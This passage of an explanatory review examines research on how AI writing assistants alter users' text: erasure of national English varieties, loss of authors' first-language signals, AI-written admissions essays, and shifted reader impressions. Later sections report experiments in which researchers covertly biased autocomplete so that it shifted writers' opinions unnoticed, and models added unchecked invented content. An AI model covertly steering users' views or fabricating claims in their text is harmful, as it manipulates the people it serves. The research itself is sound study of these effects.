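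### "Kindly do the needful"

Rewrites make it easier to see what a model removes, because the person has already chosen their words. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, counts how many markers of national varieties of English disappear in rewriting. The researchers collected 1,490 texts from emails, social media and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and, for comparison, 539 in American. Five small open models (Mistral-7B, Apertus-8B, DeepHat-7B, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-8B) rewrote every text under three different instructions, producing 22,350 rewrites.

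The researchers compiled a list of 108 markers and defined an erasure rate for each text:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) ÷ markers in the original

The sentence "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" (do what is necessary) and "revert back" (reply). If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the erasure rate is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 67%. If the model writes "Please complete the task & respond promptly", the rate is 100%.

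With the instruction to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models erased these shares of the markers:

| Type of marker | Example | Erased |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "respond" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

Courtesy markers were almost twice as likely to disappear as vocabulary. The researchers had predicted this, because a model can keep the factual content of a request while dropping the words that express respect. A program that compares meanings would detect little difference between "Respected sir" and "Hello", but a senior official in Delhi might notice the loss of deference.

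The researchers' headline figure is much lower. They say that models erased 10% of markers on average, which does not fit the 53% in the table or their own definition. By that definition, texts without markers have no erasure rate and should be left out. But their statistical test covers all 1,490 texts, and the collection contains only 624 markers, so at least 866 texts had none. (The researchers also say that they selected only texts with at least one marker, which cannot be true.)

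The most likely explanation is that the reported average counts texts without markers as having an erasure rate of zero. If 22% of the texts contained markers and the models erased 53% of those markers, the average over all texts would be about 12%, close to the 11.6% reported for the same instruction. The pooled 53% is therefore the better estimate of how often a marker disappeared under this instruction.

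The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. By the researchers' average, Mistral erased the most markers, at almost six times the rate of Qwen3, which erased the fewest. But Qwen3's rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.59, against 0.86 for Mistral). Across the five models, the more markers a model erased, the better it preserved the meaning. A model that quoted the original before discussing it could produce this pattern, because the quotation would keep every marker while the discussion changed the overall meaning. The researchers do not report checking for this.

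### Whether losing a marker is a loss

Users asked for some of these changes. Anyone who asks a tool to correct their grammar for an international reader would expect "discuss about" to become "discuss". The researchers call the removal of such features "cultural ghosting", but no speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the rewrites. A language model did some of the checking instead. The email collections also included messages from Enron and Hillary Clinton's archive. The researchers don't explain how they determined which variety of English each writer used, and a word like "kindly" isn't enough to tell, because Americans use it too.

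In interviews for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), 13 Black Americans discussed and tried AI writing tools. They valued the help with their style, but the tools failed to recognize common names and expressions in African American English, and they found the corrections hurtful and alienating. Some of this tension is hard to resolve, because tools that try to imitate Black American speech raise questions of accuracy and authenticity.

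A dominant norm can displace other ways of writing within a country as well as between countries. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the example of a tweet beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Earlier models showed a similar bias toward dominant varieties of English when they answered people. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's replies kept about 78% of the distinctive features in messages written in standard American English and 72% of those in standard British English, but 10% to 16% of those in Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English. Unlike a rewriting tool, a chatbot that answers in standard English does not replace the user's own wording.

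### Asking the model to keep the writer's voice

Navneet and colleagues also tested whether a different instruction would protect the markers. Asking the models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered the average erasure rate from 11.6% to 8.2%, a relative drop of 29%. Texts without markers lower both averages by the same proportion, so the relative drop is still meaningful. If the pooled rate also fell by 29%, the models would still erase about 38% of markers.

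Much of the improvement came without any mention of culture. A neutral instruction to improve "clarity & grammar" cut erasure by 19% compared with asking for more professional text, and adding a request to preserve cultural voice cut it by only a further 12%. The word "professional" may lead models toward one country's idea of office English.

The preservation instruction didn't make the rewrites less faithful in meaning, and they became slightly more similar to the originals. But the researchers report that "false preservation", where a marker survives but loses its social meaning, rose from 8% to 23% of cases in Mistral's output. Their example is hard to assess because "Kindly" followed by a request appears unchanged in both versions. Judgments from Indian readers would show whether the respect had been lost.

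The researchers then tried two methods that don't rely on the model following an instruction. In the first, a program tagged the markers in 200 texts and constrained the model to copy them. This cut erasure by 47% with almost no change in similarity. A strict copying rule should have saved nearly every marker, and the researchers don't explain why about half the erasure remained.

In the second method, the model wrote five versions, and the program chose the one with the highest value of:

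similarity in meaning − 0.3 × erasure rate

For example, a version with a similarity of 0.85 that erases every marker scores 0.55. One with a similarity of 0.78 that erases a third of them scores 0.68, so the program picks the second. This method reduced erasure by 31%. Both methods protect only the phrases on a list of 108 markers, which is too short to cover the English of three countries.

All five models were small, so larger commercial ones might follow such instructions better. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer words such as "I" and "my", longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" reduced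 the changes by 32% on average but did not reverse their direction. The instruction was better at stopping the models from adding dramatic phrases than from removing contractions and the first person.

That 32% is close to the 29% from the small models, although the two studies measured different things. Together they suggest that a sentence about voice helps somewhat with models of very different sizes but leaves most of the change in place.

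Asking for less editing doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' revisions with those of three commercial models given the same expert feedback. Even when asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits, the models changed the meaning more than the students did, and moved the essays in a common direction. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. When asked to correct the grammar, a model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the student's conclusion, and deleted "perhaps".

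Models also have trouble when a user names the variety they want. In Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to rewrite a research abstract in Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research for different areas", which is closer to Nigerian Pidgin than to the English a Nigerian academic would publish in. A Nigerian scholar who wants to avoid American prose may get a caricature. Kuteeva's colleague Christian Mair reports that models asked for British English cannot even keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

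### British abstracts that no longer look British

Mair's observation comes from informal tests. Utami and Sasano (2026) measured something similar on a larger scale in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*. A person's first language (L1) can leave traces in their fluent English. For example, Japanese has no articles, and research abstracts by Japanese authors have tended to use "a" and "the" less often than those by Europeans.

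The researchers trained two models to guess which of eight backgrounds an author had from a paper's title and abstract: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They trained the models on 1,600 abstracts and tested them on 1,200 others from computational linguistics, 50 for each background in each of three periods. The labels came from authors' names and the countries of their institutions, not from asking authors their first language, so a British researcher with a Chinese name would not have counted as British.

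The main measure, F1, combines two others. Recall is the share of, say, British abstracts that the classifier labels British. Precision is the share of abstracts labelled British that really are British. F1 is then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One classifier, based on Qwen3-14B, had an average F1 of 0.73 on papers published up to 2015, 0.64 on those from 2016 to 2022, and 0.62 on those from 2023 to 2025. The other classifier showed a similar decline. For both, the drop was significant between the first two periods, when neural machine translation spread, but not between the last two, when chatbots arrived, so AI rewriting cannot have started the trend. Changes in research topics and in who publishes may also have contributed.

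To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers had GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B revise the same abstracts under three instructions, the lightest of which asked only for proofreading. No model classified its own rewrites. F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.35 in every combination. Rewriting therefore hid an author's background more than the passage of a decade had.

British abstracts most often lost their recognizable national style. After GPT-4o rewrote those from the earliest period, the share that the Qwen3 classifier recognized as British fell from 56% to 11%. Utami and Sasano conclude that the classifier mistook many rewritten texts from other groups for American ones. Readers can use the published precision and recall to estimate how often it used each label, out of 400 abstracts per period.

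| Published | British abstracts recognized | Labelled American | Labelled Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 56% → 11% | 58 → 114 | 47 → 86 |
| 2016–2022 | 32% → 7% | 44 → 105 | 84 → 131 |
| 2023–2025 | 28% → 5% | 85 → 97 | 106 → 168 |

The arrows show the change from the original abstracts to GPT-4o's rewrites. For older papers, the rewrites roughly doubled the number of abstracts labelled American, which fits the researchers' interpretation. But the number labelled Korean also rose, and for the newest papers it rose much more than the number labelled American. By the same calculation, the Gemma classifier labelled about 222 of the 400 newest rewrites Korean. GPT-4o is unlikely to be making people write like Koreans. The classifier had learned from abstracts that no model had rewritten, and it may have assigned unfamiliar, polished text to whichever label fitted least badly.

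The drop in how often the classifier recognizes British writing is therefore solid evidence that rewriting removes British features, but the American label is weaker evidence of what replaces them. A new classifier trained on rewritten abstracts would help, and might also detect traces of first languages that the old one missed.

Other evidence makes a move toward American forms plausible. Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten models on pairs of sentences that differed only in using an American or a British form. The British version was less predictable for all ten, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. In all five model families, the gap was wider after tuning. A model that rewrites a British sentence word by word will therefore tend to favour the American form where either would fit.

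The rewriting test overstates what happens in practice, because few researchers run every abstract through a single model. Some groups' abstracts also remained more recognizable than others. After GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from the newest papers, the Qwen3 classifier still recognized 55% of the Chinese ones, and it was right 89% of the time when it labelled a rewrite Chinese.

Polishing can also shift different groups' writing in the same direction without making the groups write alike. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which several models polished abstracts by Chinese researchers and abstracts by native English speakers. In both groups, the vocabulary became more complex and the sentence structure simpler, but the differences in complexity between the groups largely remained.

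## 2024 to 2026: Application essays and profiles written with AI

Admissions officers usually know applicants only on paper, and applicants use the personal essay to explain who they are and what they want. The 2023 experiment on self-introductions showed that an AI assistant can change which topics people cover when they introduce themselves. Since 2024, researchers have studied application essays and other writing that readers use to judge strangers. They have measured whose style AI-written essays resemble, how many applicants submit such essays, and what readers conclude about the writers.

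### Whose essays the models' writing resembles

*Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150,000 real college application essays with more than 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for the same questions. The applicants had applied to the University of California system or to an engineering school at an elite private university. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) measured how often each essay used certain kinds of words, such as verbs, articles and pronouns, and certain punctuation. Earlier research found that these measures help predict an applicant's household income and test scores.

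The AI essays varied less in style than the human ones. They were closest to essays by applicants who lived in better-off areas and whose parents had been to college. According to the paper's summary, they most resembled men's writing, but the evidence on gender is mixed. On the features that differed most between men and women, they were closer to the men's essays. Among public school applicants, or when the researchers analysed several features together, the AI essays were more often closer to the women's.

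In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), Alvero, Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on LIWC counts from the essays of nearly 60,000 University of California applicants. The classifiers predicted whether an applicant had a college-educated parent, whether they had attended a private school, and whether their grades were above or below the median. The team then ran them on essays written by four AI models.

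| Essays by | College-educated parent | Private school | Below-median grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human applicants (actual share) | 51% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 84% | 61% |

The first two columns fit the 2024 finding that AI essays resemble those of privileged applicants. The third is harder to explain, because the classifiers labelled Claude 3 Haiku's essays as the work of privately educated children of graduates who nevertheless had weak grades. The model may really write that way, but the classifiers were only moderately accurate and had to pick one of two labels for text unlike anything in their training. The classifier that labelled so many of GPT-4o's rewritten abstracts as Korean had the same problem.

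All four models are old by late 2026, so these percentages may not hold for the models applicants use now. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) is a newer comparison of 1,000 essays by GPT-5-mini with 1,600 by students who had enrolled at three US institutions. It examines meaning more than style, and claims that good human thinking includes ideas that AI essays miss.

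Telling a model about an applicant's background seems to help very little. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), by Lee, Alvero, Joachims and Kizilcec, compared essays by eight models with about 29,000 by human applicants. The researchers prompted the models with the essay question alone, and then with details of an applicant's background as well. The added details barely made the essays more like those of applicants from that background. The two sets of AI essays were more like each other than like the human essays.

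This study also found less resemblance between AI essays and those of any one group of applicants than the 2024 study had. The evidence is therefore stronger that models have a narrow style of their own than that they write like privileged applicants. All of these comparisons used essays that a model wrote from scratch. An applicant who asks for help with a finished draft would keep more of their own style.

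A model may also change the story an applicant tells. Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) argue in *AI constructs gendered struggle narratives* that AI-written accounts of hardship follow gendered patterns, and they consider how this could affect the way young applicants see themselves.

### AI essays at a public policy school

The best evidence on real use comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive US master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each application included at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not received prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

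The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector that labels a text as human, AI-written or mixed and reports its confidence. They counted an essay only if GPTZero labelled it AI-written with high confidence, which should mean that a model produced most of the text. The earlier applications provided a check on false alarms, because the 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release and almost nobody could have used it for that cycle or the two before it. GPTZero flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants in those three cycles.

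By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that met this standard. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers set aside mixed essays and GPTZero may have missed some AI-written ones. A second detector, Pangram, gave similar results.

International applicants used AI much more than domestic applicants (69% versus 39%). GPTZero did not seem to wrongly flag international applicants more often than others in the years before ChatGPT. Language probably explains only part of the gap. The gap was wider than the one between applicants who had to submit an English test score and those who did not, and scores on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, made little difference. Language may therefore not be the only reason Indian writers relied more on GPT-4o, either.

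To see whether AI improved the essays, Isley and colleagues had a language model score each one on seven scales, including grammar, clarity, voice and commitment to public service. They combined the seven scores, weighting them to best match the ratings five admissions officers gave a sample of essays. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings.

Measured this way, essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025, international applicants had gained about twice as much in these areas as domestic applicants. Scores for leadership, public service and answering the question also rose, but they had started rising before ChatGPT. A language model scored the essays and may have rated prose like its own too highly. When setting the weights, the researchers also left out 22 ratings of essays that officers thought were very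 likely AI-written, because suspicion seemed to have lowered those ratings. The combined score is therefore closer to the opinion of a reader who does not suspect AI use.

### The admissions penalty

Real officers may well suspect something. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay in an application went with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. To account for them, Isley and colleagues used a method called double machine learning, which assumes that:

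admission = θ × (number of AI-written essays) + g(the rest of the application) + chance

Here θ is the effect of one more AI-written essay, and g can be a function of almost any shape. One program uses the rest of the application, including grades, work experience and recommendation letters, to predict how many AI-written essays an applicant submitted. Another predicts whether the school admitted that person. The method then compares the two programs' errors. If people with more AI-written essays than predicted also got in less often than predicted, θ is negative.

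With about 400 facts about each applicant in the model, θ was −1.5 percentage points per essay, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so the typical penalty was about 3.5 points. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points per applicant. The difference between the two estimates suggests that better writing offset roughly 1.1 points per essay, less than half of the penalty from suspicion or some other drawback.

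These estimates depend on how complete the list of facts is. For example, someone who applied in a hurry might have used AI and also submitted a weaker application in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers did not analyse the 2025 decisions because the school had changed its admissions process after seeing their early results.

The school did not run detectors on essays, so officers could have penalized AI use only if they noticed it themselves. To test whether they could, the researchers asked the same five officers to rate how likely AI was to have written each essay in the sample. GPTZero had labelled half of the essays AI-written. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, an officer would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same score. GPTZero had classified as human about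 a third of the essays that officers leaned toward calling AI-written.

Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. Each step toward "very likely AI" on a six-point scale went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, after adjustment for measured quality and facts about the applicant. That adds up to a difference of about half a point out of six between the two ends of the scale. Whether AI had actually written the essay made no significant difference once the researchers took suspicion into account.

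If suspicion itself lowers ratings, applicants who write their own essays in a chatbot-like style will get lower ratings too. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which essays officers suspected. An officer who found an essay hollow might have both rated it low and guessed that AI wrote it. A better test would attach "AI-written" labels to essays at random. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues using Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI tool.

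### What readers infer about the writer

Admissions decisions combine many judgments. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to examine separately the different impressions that AI-assisted text creates. It covers political opinions rather than profiles, but its readers judged the writers as well as the text.

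In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT) then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. Writers edited the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the human and AI-assisted paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI was involved.

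AI assistance changed the average judgment on all 29. The table gives some of the changes on a 100-point scale.

| Reader's impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| How informative the text is | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer is | +9.6 |
| How clear the text is | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer is | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion is | +4.5 |
| How friendly the writer is | +4.5 |
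| How angry the writer is | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers of the AI versions were better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. AI multiplied the odds of a reader choosing a higher level of education by 5.3. If a reader had a 50% chance of thinking that the writer of the original paragraph had a degree, that chance would rise to about 84% with the AI version. AI multiplied the odds by 4.4 for higher income, 4.1 for being a native speaker and 1.1 for being white.

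Few of these writers meant to reveal their income or schooling. Readers picked up impressions that the writers, in Goffman's terms, "gave off" unintentionally. Someone checking whether a paragraph states their opinion correctly could easily approve it without noticing that it also makes them sound richer.

All three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways and by similar amounts. How much the writer had contributed mattered more than the choice of model, and writing a full paragraph first removed about half of the distortion. On the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. The average change was 6.0 points when the researchers asked the model to improve the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when they asked for a rewrite.

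AI assistance also made the writers seem more alike. Ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities. Writers who seemed unusually unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in confidence ratings, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Part of this difference would appear even if AI helped everyone equally, since some paragraphs scored low only because their readers happened to be harsh.

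### Writers left most of the text alone

Writers could have corrected these impressions, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. When they did, the median edited version was about 96% the same as the original, character for character. In 63% of cases, writers said they would rather use the AI paragraph than their own to explain their opinion. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

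Saving effort cannot explain this preference, because the writers had already finished their own paragraphs. They may have edited lightly to save effort, since nothing important depended on the result. Röttger and colleagues note that people may check a text more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake.

When writers rated how acceptable various effects of AI would be, sounding clearer averaged 81 out of 100, while having their political views seem more extreme averaged only 35. They still mostly approved paragraphs that had both effects.

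The researchers tried to remove the second effect while keeping the first. They recruited 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, and gave the model only the writers' bullet points. Without intervention, AI made opinions seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, it made them seem 6.2 points more extreme, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

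A more elaborate method worked better, cutting the distortion to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. The researchers used the ratings from the main experiment to train two models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other predicted, from the bullet points, how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The writing model then produced several paragraphs, and the program chose the one whose predicted score was closest to the score predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

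Choosing paragraphs that seemed less extreme reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own from 59% to 49%. It also reduced the boosts to apparent confidence and to clarity by about 27% each. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so a program that makes writers seem less extreme also makes them seem somewhat less confident. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave the distortion in, because writers like the more faithful tool less.

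Two further experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers played a game with 20 pence of real money, some of which they could send to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times the amount sent and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to authors whose paragraphs were AI-assisted. In the second, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones.

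Both effects were larger when the AI version had changed readers' impressions more. Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion, not AI assistance as such, gives writers the advantage. Their results suggest that weak originals could also explain it. AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so the pairs with the most distortion probably included many poor human paragraphs, and almost any competent rewrite of those would have earned more trust.

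### LinkedIn posts and a null result

Joos and colleagues tested a lighter kind of help by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemma3:4b refine six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each model refined each post under four different instructions, producing 48 altered posts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users then rated one original and three altered posts for trustworthiness and transparency, without any hint that AI was involved. The users later guessed which posts AI had altered.

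The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. They expected the altered posts to score higher, as they had in a pilot with 20 people. Instead, the differences on a five-point scale were 0.016 for trustworthiness and 0.013 for transparency, and neither was significant. The final sample included the 20 pilot participants, which should have favoured the hypothesis and so makes the null result more convincing.

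The study was precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. The confidence interval for trustworthiness runs from −0.093 to 0.125, and its upper end equals about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In the political study, impressions changed by an average of 4.8 points even with the least distorting instruction.

Both results can be right. The LinkedIn users had written complete posts for a public audience, and the political study found smaller changes when the model had a full text and when the original was strong. Joos and colleagues also asked only about trustworthiness and transparency. Their readers might still have thought the people who wrote the altered posts were better educated or more confident. With only six original posts, the LinkedIn result may not extend to bios or profile summaries, in which people describe themselves directly.

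Tools can also differ even when their average effect is zero. Readers rated Claude's versions 0.18 points more trustworthy than Gemma's. Posts also scored 0.23 points higher on trustworthiness when the model was asked to add an idea of its own than when it was asked only to refine the text, although no one, including the author, had checked the new idea. On a profile, an invented idea could be a skill or an achievement, like the team that LinkedIn's feature wrongly credited to a marketing director.

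Readers were poor at telling which posts AI had altered. They recognized 43% of the altered posts as AI-altered and 67% of the originals as human, mainly because they tended to assume that a person had written everything. Asking the model not to sound like AI seemed to make its posts easier to detect. Readers spotted 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the ones that the model had only been told to refine. The admissions officers did better, but they had read many applications before, and they were judging essays that AI had mostly written, all on the same question.

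### Does AI help level the field for applicants?

Applicants were already unequal before chatbots. Wealthy families can pay consultants to plan and edit an essay, and students from well-off schools are more likely to know what selective colleges want. A chatbot can give feedback to people who have no adviser, often for free, and correct the grammar of someone with good ideas who is writing in a second language. On this view, a shift toward the style of privileged applicants is what disadvantaged applicants need, and objecting to it protects people who already write that way.

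The evidence supports the first step of this argument. At the policy school, international applicants' grammar and clarity improved the most. In the political study, AI made people sound more educated and more like native speakers, and it most helped those who had come across as least confident. The evidence is discouraging on the next step, that better writing leads to better outcomes.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, examined 81,663 applications to a selective US engineering school from 2020 to 2024. They classed applicants as lower-income if they qualified for a fee waiver, which requires documented financial need. They estimated the share of each essay that resembles AI text by comparing its wording with real essays from before ChatGPT and with essays written by GPT-4o. This share averaged 3% to 5% even before ChatGPT, so low values are weak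 evidence of AI use.

In the 2024 cycle, the average estimate was 10.2% for applicants with fee waivers and 8.0% for the others, a small difference (d = 0.15). The gap was clearer in the group with the highest estimates, which included 22.7% of applicants with waivers and 18.7% of those without. This fits the idea that people use AI in place of help they cannot afford. Essays by applicants with and without waivers had also become more alike in word length and vocabulary, with the largest changes among those with waivers.

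Higher estimated AI use went with worse results for everyone. In the researchers' model, it multiplies an applicant's odds of success (admission or a place on the waiting list) by:

e^(b × estimated AI share)

Here e is about 2.718, and b is −0.92 for applicants without a waiver and −1.95 for those with one. At an estimated share of 13%, the odds are about 11% lower for applicants without a waiver and 22% lower for those with one. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as more than twice as large for lower-income applicants.

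AI use was associated with a similar loss in percentage points for both groups, but a far greater relative loss for poorer applicants. In 2024, 26.3% of applicants without a waiver and 12.3% of those with one succeeded. Applying the formula lowers these rates to about 24.0% and 9.8%, a loss of between 2 and 3 points for each group. That loss is about a fifth of the lower-income group's original rate, compared with about 9% of the other group's.

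These results don't prove that AI use caused the rejections, and Lee and colleagues treat them as associations. Weaker applicants may have relied on AI more, and the adjustments for grades and test scores may not fully capture that. The 2024 cycle was also the first after the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, and the pandemic had disrupted schooling more for poorer students. The two groups' success rates had already begun to diverge in 2022.

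They suggest two reasons why lower-income applicants might be penalized more for using AI. These applicants may have less practice at blending AI text into their own, which makes it easier to recognize. Officers may also distrust a polished essay when the rest of the application leads them to expect rougher writing. The second reason would especially weaken the levelling argument, because officers would be most suspicious of the applicants with the most to gain from polish. Neither study tested this second explanation. Isley and colleagues found a penalty across all applicants but gave no separate figure for international applicants, who used AI most and whose writing improved most.

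How AI use affects an applicant's chances may depend largely on the school's rules. The policy school banned AI, so an applicant who used it was breaking a promise, and an officer who noticed had a reason to object. Where a school allows AI help, the same polish might not hurt an applicant, but it might also help less. If nearly every essay is clear and correct, officers learn little from clarity and may give more weight to grades, recommendations or interviews, where applicants who could not afford an essay coach may also be at a disadvantage.

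Using AI to correct grammar leaves an applicant's story intact, but a model that supplies the story tends to write in its own narrow style, and telling it about the applicant's background does little to change that. Applicants whose strongest case is their unusual life have the most to lose from a generic essay.

The effect on writers themselves may also differ between groups. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, the 2025 study of people's belief that they direct their own lives, looked at people who wrote professional self-descriptions with AI. Employed participants relied on the AI more and felt somewhat more in control afterward, while unemployed participants tended to feel less in control. The researchers could not assign employment at random, so something else about the two groups may explain the difference. But people looking for work are among those who most need a good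 profile, and using AI to improve it may leave them less confident that their own efforts matter.

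## 2023 to 2026: Whether writers notice, and whether warnings help

Writers who notice how a tool is changing their text can choose whether to keep the change. The claim that they don't notice can mean several things. They may not realize that the suggestions are biased. They may see the bias but believe it didn't affect them. Or they may see the effect, not mind it, and leave the text unedited. Telling people that a tool is biased gives new information only to those who hadn't noticed the bias.

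Most of the evidence is about opinions. Researchers can set an assistant to argue for one side of an issue, then ask people what they noticed and what they now think.

### An assistant that took sides on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment about social media that Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed. In it, 1,506 participants in the United States replied to a Reddit-style post. About a third wrote alone. The others had an inline assistant, powered by the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that argued either for or against social media.

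To bias the model's suggestions, the researchers added a hidden instruction before the writer's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). The suggestions still matched the views of writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the model was finishing a sentence the writer had started.

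The judges also labelled the sentences in the posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The paper reports that people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it favoured. That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it probably means that the odds doubled, which would raise 28% to about 44% and 38% to about 55%.

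People in a hurry shifted most, so convenience explains part of the effect. But those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still shifted significantly (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall).

The assistants shifted writers' opinions less than they shifted the posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

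The researchers then asked the 1,000 or so people with an assistant what they had made of it.

| Answer | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument | 34% | 20% |

People were more likely to notice the suggestions' slant when they disagreed with it, but even then more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. They were less likely to say the suggestions had affected them when they disagreed, perhaps because they had accepted fewer.

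The questions were imprecise. Someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no clear way to answer whether they were "balanced and reasonable". The researchers also asked about people's original views only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced those answers slightly. Some people it had persuaded may therefore have been counted as agreeing with it all along.

The answers also don't prove that people misjudged the assistant's effect on them. The share who called social media good rose by 10 percentage points, which could happen if only 10 people in 100 changed their answer. The 20% to 34% who reported an influence could include all 10. The denials are harder to reconcile with the posts, which shifted more. But to count how many people were wrong, researchers would need to know what each person would have written or thought without the assistant.

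### A warning and a debriefing that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues came closer to this by recording people's opinions in advance. Their two experiments appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) reports the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost.

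In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

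People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments themselves cannot fully explain the shift. Part of the difference may come from the assistant repeating its case while people wrote.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, and Scientific American reports that this held across all the topics studied. These people chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted nothing in the first experiment probably included more opponents of testing. That would make a shift toward testing harder to detect.

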